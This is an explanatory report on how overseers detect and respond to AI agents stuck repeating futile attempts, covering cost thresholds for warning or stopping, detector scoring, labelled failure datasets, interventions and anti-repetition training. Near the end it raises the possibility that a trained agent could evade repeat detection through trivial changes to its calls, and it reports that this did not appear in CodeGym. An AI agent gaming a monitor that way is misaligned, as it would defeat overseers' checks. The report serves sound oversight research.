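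If the correction rescues neither attempt, both may still share the problem it describes. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzles in which a legal move can make the board unsolvable without warning. When told that the board was lost, the agents restarted, but most built another dead end even though the information was true and relevant. A correction that helps only one attempt is better evidence that the failures differ, provided that the agent followed it both times.

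The test requires too many continuations for an overseer to use during a run. Suppose that 30% of continuations succeed with the placebo and 60% with the correction. With 32 continuations of each kind, the difference would be about two and a half times its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. Testing two attempts would take 128 continuations. Researchers could still use the test to label a few hundred pairs of failed attempts, then measure how often faster detectors make false merges and false splits.

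## When to warn or stop an agent, and what happens next

A detector can usually give the overseer only a probability that an agent is wasting its time. Whether that probability is high enough to justify a warning or a stop depends on how much harm would come from intervening needlessly and how much from failing to intervene.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the current attempt is a futile repeat. Let C_i be the cost of intervening when the attempt was worth making, and C_w the cost of letting a futile repeat run on. An overseer who intervenes can expect to lose (1 − *p*) · C_i, and one who does nothing can expect to lose *p* · C_w. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

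p > C_i ÷ (C_i + C_w).

Suppose a futile repeat wastes $4, a mistaken warning costs $1 because it distracts the agent, and a mistaken stop costs $12 because it throws away good work. If *p* is the probability that the agent's next attempt is a futile repeat, the overseer should warn the agent when *p* is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%, and stop it only when *p* is above 12 ÷ (12 + 4) = 75%.

Now suppose that 10% of the attempts a detector checks are futile repeats. The detector catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. In 1,000 checks, it flags 90 of the 100 futile repeats and 45 of the other 900 attempts. So 90 of its 135 alarms, or 67%, are correct, which justifies a warning but not a stop. On average, warning the agent saves $2.33 per alarm, while stopping it loses $1.33.

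A second alarm could justify a stop. The odds of a futile repeat are 1 to 9 before any alarm. Each alarm multiplies them by 90 ÷ 5 = 18, so they are 2 to 1 after one alarm and 36 to 1 after two. This assumes the alarms are independent. A detector that misclassifies an attempt once will probably do so again, so the second alarm should come from a different kind of check.

The rule also holds only if an intervention always ends the repetition. Stopping the agent does, but the agent may ignore a warning. If a warning works a fraction *e* of the time, the threshold rises to C_i ÷ (C_i + *e* · C_w). With the values of C_i and C_w above, a warning that works half the time is worth giving only if *p* is above 33%. If *p* is 67%, a warning is worth giving if it works more than one time in eight.

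The cost of a mistaken stop depends partly on whether a new run would succeed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied teams of cooperating agents on web tasks. They repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. At that rate, if a finished task is worth $20, an overseer who restarts a run that would have succeeded loses about $10.50 on average, plus the price of the new run. The loss is smaller if the original run was going to fail for some other reason.

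Waiting costs less as the run nears its budget limit, because a futile repeat can't waste more than what is left. With $1 left, the threshold for stopping the run rises from 75% to 92%.

### False alarms add up

A detector may check the same run many times. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%.

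At 5% per check, as in the earlier example, the chance over the whole run is 92%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a rate of about 0.1% per check.

Real checks are not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one of an agent's habits will do so repeatedly. False alarms therefore affect fewer runs than calculated here.

### How to score a detector

No single number covers everything an overseer needs to know about a detector.

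One way to test a detector is to give it pairs of failed attempts and count its false merges (different failures it calls the same) separately from its false splits (matching failures it calls different). As with duplicate bug reports, overall accuracy can mislead if most pairs have the same answer. When Luan and colleagues restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning, the same failure came back in 68% of the new runs. A detector that always answered "same" would have been right on about two thirds of those pairs.

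An overseer who stops a run at the first alarm also needs to know what share of the runs worth continuing trigger at least one alarm. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate looks excellent when scored by pairs, but it might interrupt more than a third of good runs.

The delay between the start of the futile repetition and the alarm, measured in steps or tokens, also matters. Even a correct alarm saves almost nothing if it comes at step 95 of a 100-step run.

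A detector should also do better than a step limit, which is easy to build and can catch failures because failed runs tend to be longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on Lite and Verified, two sets of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. It counted each thought, action and result as a separate step.

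| Agent and tasks | Average, successful | Average, failed | Longest successful | Longest failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 | 80 | 297 | 296 |
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 | 178 | 537 | 351 |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 | 136 | 192 | 691 |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54 | 99 | 295 | 297 |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 | 180 | 447 | 377 |
| Prometheus, Verified | 147 | 221 | 546 | 715 |

Failed runs were longer on average in every row, by between 13% and 82%. The usefulness of a step limit would have varied a great deal. For Prometheus on Lite, a limit of 192 steps would have kept every success and cut short the longest failures. The same limit on Verified, where Prometheus used a different model, would have lost some successes. SWE-agent's longest run on each set of tasks was a success, so any limit low enough to stop a failed run would also have stopped at least one successful run.

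To compare a detector fairly with a step limit, a researcher can set the limit so that both stop the same number of runs that would have succeeded, and then measure which saves more tokens.

A good detector should outperform the limit most clearly on runs like those for the issue sympy-12236, where a mathematics program divided polynomials incorrectly. Prometheus and OpenHands both wrongly blamed the program's handling of symbols. When their fixes led to new errors, both agents kept their diagnosis and tried to patch the errors with more code. A rule that detects repeated calls or messages could easily miss this, while an overseer comparing diagnoses might have caught it early.

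### Labelled failures and their gaps

Researchers need labelled runs to measure any of this. The best-known collection is MAST, which sorts the failures of cooperating agents into 14 kinds, including step repetition. A language model assigned the labels in its main dataset. In MAST's own check, cited in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the model agreed with experts in 94% of cases (kappa 0.77). These figures cover all 14 kinds together, so they don't show how well the model recognises repetition.

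Luan and colleagues' dataset, SymFail, contains the 536 failed runs and groups MAST's most common kinds of failure into four categories. Three people labelled every run independently, and a fourth reviewed their labels and made the final decision. For each category, the table shows how well the first three agreed on whether it was present, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

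| Category | Fleiss' kappa | Runs on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking one of the task's constraints | 0.70 | 91% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.37 | 69% |
| Carrying on despite an unresolved problem | 0.72 | 79% |
| Plan, action and outcome don't match | 0.69 | 83% |

Repetition was by far the hardest label for the annotators to agree on. Of the 123 labels that only the fourth annotator proposed, 86 were for repeated or stalled progress.

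SymFail's written rule for repetition is close to the "already refuted" test. It counts as repetition when an agent does the same thing, or something equivalent, after the record has established that its plan cannot succeed. A single justified retry or a retry based on new evidence doesn't count. It isn't clear how much this rule helps people agree, because Luan and colleagues also give the low agreement as a reason for having it.

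Other datasets label where a run went wrong, and people often disagree about that too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had caused a failure. Only 16.2% of the marked steps were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports better agreement on the decisive step, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.64.

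For *TRAIL* (2025), four people with software experience marked 841 errors in recorded runs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticises these labels because similar errors are marked in different places and some explanations contradict the text they refer to.

One important gap for judging repetition is that these collections label errors, steps or whole runs, but not whether two attempts within a run used the same approach. The closest substitute is the test Luan and colleagues used to decide whether a new run had reproduced an old failure. A language model checked whether the new run contained an error of the same category, with the same mechanism and a corresponding role in the run, and whether evidence supported the match. In one case, three continuations from the same point gave three different unsupported answers, which counted as different failures of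 the same general kind. Luan and colleagues audited 72 of the model's judgements and found five clear mistakes, all cases where the model had classed matching failures as different.

The other gap is a shortage of successful runs, which are needed to measure how often a detector would stop a successful run by mistake. According to *AgentCompass* (2025), annotators found errors in 144 of TRAIL's 148 runs. *MASIF* (2026) collected 1,828 runs, of which 258 succeeded, but all 223 of its runs on SWE-bench failed.

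### Do agents notice by themselves?

An overseer may not need to intervene if the agent is about to notice the repetition. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice it by freezing agent runs at points where the history contained repeated actions, then asking various models for the next action. A model did well if it recognised the repetition and tried something else.

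The share of clearly bad answers ranged from 21% for DeepSeek-reasoner to 59% for Llama-3.1-70B, and was 34.5% for GPT-4o. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current ones may do much better. The scores are approximate because a language model rated the answers, and its ratings matched human ratings in only 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark.

### Blocking, reminding and stopping

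Chen and colleagues compared several interventions in their DeLoop experiments. They used Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks, with the harness summarising older steps.

| Response to repetition | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Refuse the call and return the earlier result with a warning | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
| Ask the model to criticise its own behaviour | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 |
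| Remind the model that it seems stuck | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 |
| End the run | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 |

The agent kept proposing the calls that the harness blocked. It proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with blocking and 69.8% without, so blocking the calls saved no tokens.

Self-criticism and reminders also had little effect. With self-criticism, 55.3% of runs had a repeat, and with reminders 58.7% did, compared with 57.3% with no intervention. Under the decision rule, a warning that has almost no effect isn't worth giving, however certain the detector is. Meta's trial of Wink suggests that other agents may respond better.

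Ending the run saved about 10% of the tokens but lost about 14% of the successes, so the agent solved slightly fewer tasks per token than it did without intervention. With 300 tasks, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance, but the results don't support stopping this agent as soon as it seems stuck.

### What the agent can see

An agent is much more likely to repeat a call when it can no longer see the record of that call. Chen and colleagues took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs and asked for the next action eight times from each, with and without the record of the most recent completed call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

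However, keeping a list of past actions does not solve the problem. When the harness's summaries included a trace or ledger of earlier calls, between 52.0% and 62.7% of runs still contained a repeat, about the same as with ordinary summaries. This may be partly because a small risk at each step adds up over a run. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at every step, about 40% of 15-step runs would contain at least one repeat. In a long run, the agent also has many earlier calls it could repeat.

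Another experiment is relevant to what a warning should say. Chen and colleagues chose 150 points where repeating a call was useless and 80 where it was reasonable because the same call had already returned different results. They then changed the history and measured how often the agent made the call.

| What the history contained | Useless repeats | Reasonable retries |
|---|---|---|
| Only the steps before the call was first made | 73.7% | 68.4% |
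| The same steps, plus a note saying what the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| The full history, including the earlier call | 16.5% | 51.7% |

The note discouraged both useful and useless calls, while the full history mostly discouraged the useless ones, probably because it also shows what has changed since the call was last made. A warning that reads only "this returns 08:00" could therefore discourage a retry that would now work. In the clinic, it would be safer to tell the agent what attempt 3 returned and that someone has since restored the time-zone data.

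### Restarting and going back

If a run fails, the overseer can restart it with advice. Luan and colleagues tested this on their 536 failed runs, and also tested intervening partway through a run.

| Response | Tries allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart without advice | 3 | 6.9% |
| Restart after the agents review their failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Restart with advice from a separate critic | 3 | 3.7% |
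| Go back to the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Go back to a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Go back to a suspicious step with targeted advice | 1 | 20.1% |

Neither kind of advice made restarts more successful, perhaps because the advice was based on the failed answer and not on the steps that led to it. The differences between the three kinds of restart were small enough to be due to chance.

The most successful method used fixed rules and a judge model to check each new step, while the agents were running, for the four kinds of problem in SymFail. When a step looked suspicious enough, the system paused the run, reconstructed everything before that step from its records, and let the agents continue from there with an instruction suited to the problem. For repetition, the instruction was to take an action that would make progress, and it included a description of the repeated steps and the unfinished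 goal.

The experiment doesn't show whether the choice of step or the advice made the difference, since the random and last steps came without targeted advice. It also used only runs known to have failed. An overseer would sometimes interrupt a good run by mistake, and these results don't show how much harm that would do.

### Falling entropy as an early warning

Some loops may be detectable before the first repeat. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that command-line agents' choices became steadily more predictable tens to hundreds of turns before a loop began.

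They measured this with entropy, which for a set of possible actions with probabilities *p*ₖ is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

If an agent is equally likely to take any of four actions, the entropy is 2 bits. If one action has a 97% probability and the other three have 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. Duan and colleagues calculated entropy from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in each action, so an overseer without access to those probabilities cannot use the method.

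Their detector compares the entropy of recent actions with values from runs that did not loop. It uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which in effect pairs every recent value with every value from those runs and counts how often the recent value is lower. If the recent value is lower in nearly every pair, the agent has become unusually predictable.

Duan and colleagues then tried two responses. One adjusted the temperature to make the agent's actions more varied, and the other replaced the history with a summary. The table shows the share of runs that looped.

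| Model | No intervention | Adjusted temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Both responses helped somewhat. Duan and colleagues prefer summaries because they preserved accuracy better in strong models.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that summaries made repetition more common. A fixed temperature of 0.7 also raised their agent's loop rate, from 57.3% to 63.3%, although the agent solved slightly more tasks. Timing may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' harness summarised the history whenever it grew too long, which could remove records the agent still needed. Summarising may help more when an agent is already heading into a loop and its history is part of the problem.

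Low entropy is not proof of trouble, though. An agent adding the same header to 20 files is also very predictable.

### Training agents not to repeat themselves

Chen and colleagues got much larger reductions by changing the model itself. As described earlier, they trained it on pairs of its own actions. Their method, direct preference optimization, tries to minimise

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺) ÷ π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) ÷ π₀(y⁻))]).

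Here *y*⁺ is the action that broke the loop and *y*⁻ is the repeat. π is the probability of an action under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.05, controls how strongly the model responds to the difference.

In one training run, the good action's average log-probability fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1, while the repeat's fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The part in square brackets is about −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9. Multiplying by β gives 4.2, which reduces the loss from 0.69 to about 0.01. The model learned mainly to avoid the repeat and did not become more likely to choose the recorded alternative.

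The table shows the results before and after training, with the harness summarising older steps throughout.

| Model | Runs with a repeat | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

After training, the smallest model solved about as many tasks as before in a third of the steps, and the two larger models' success rates rose by about 7 percentage points. The smallest model saved many steps by giving its answer sooner. At points where the original model had looped, it ended the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6% before training.

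That could be a problem if training went too far. With a higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved just 19.3% of them. An agent that takes so few steps has little chance to repeat itself, so a low loop rate is a good sign only if the agent still solves its tasks.

The benefit also varied by environment. When Chen and colleagues added training pairs from other kinds of task, the share of runs containing a repeat fell from 22.4% to 1.2% on a web-research benchmark, with no loss of accuracy. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, 83.5% of runs still contained a repeat, and the success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

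A trained agent might also avoid exact repeats by making trivial changes to its calls. This doesn't seem to have happened in CodeGym, where near-duplicate calls fell from 34.3% to 19.0% of Qwen3-8B's actions. But both measures compare single calls, so they don't show whether training would stop an agent from retrying a failed idea in new code, as the clinic's agent did in attempt 2.
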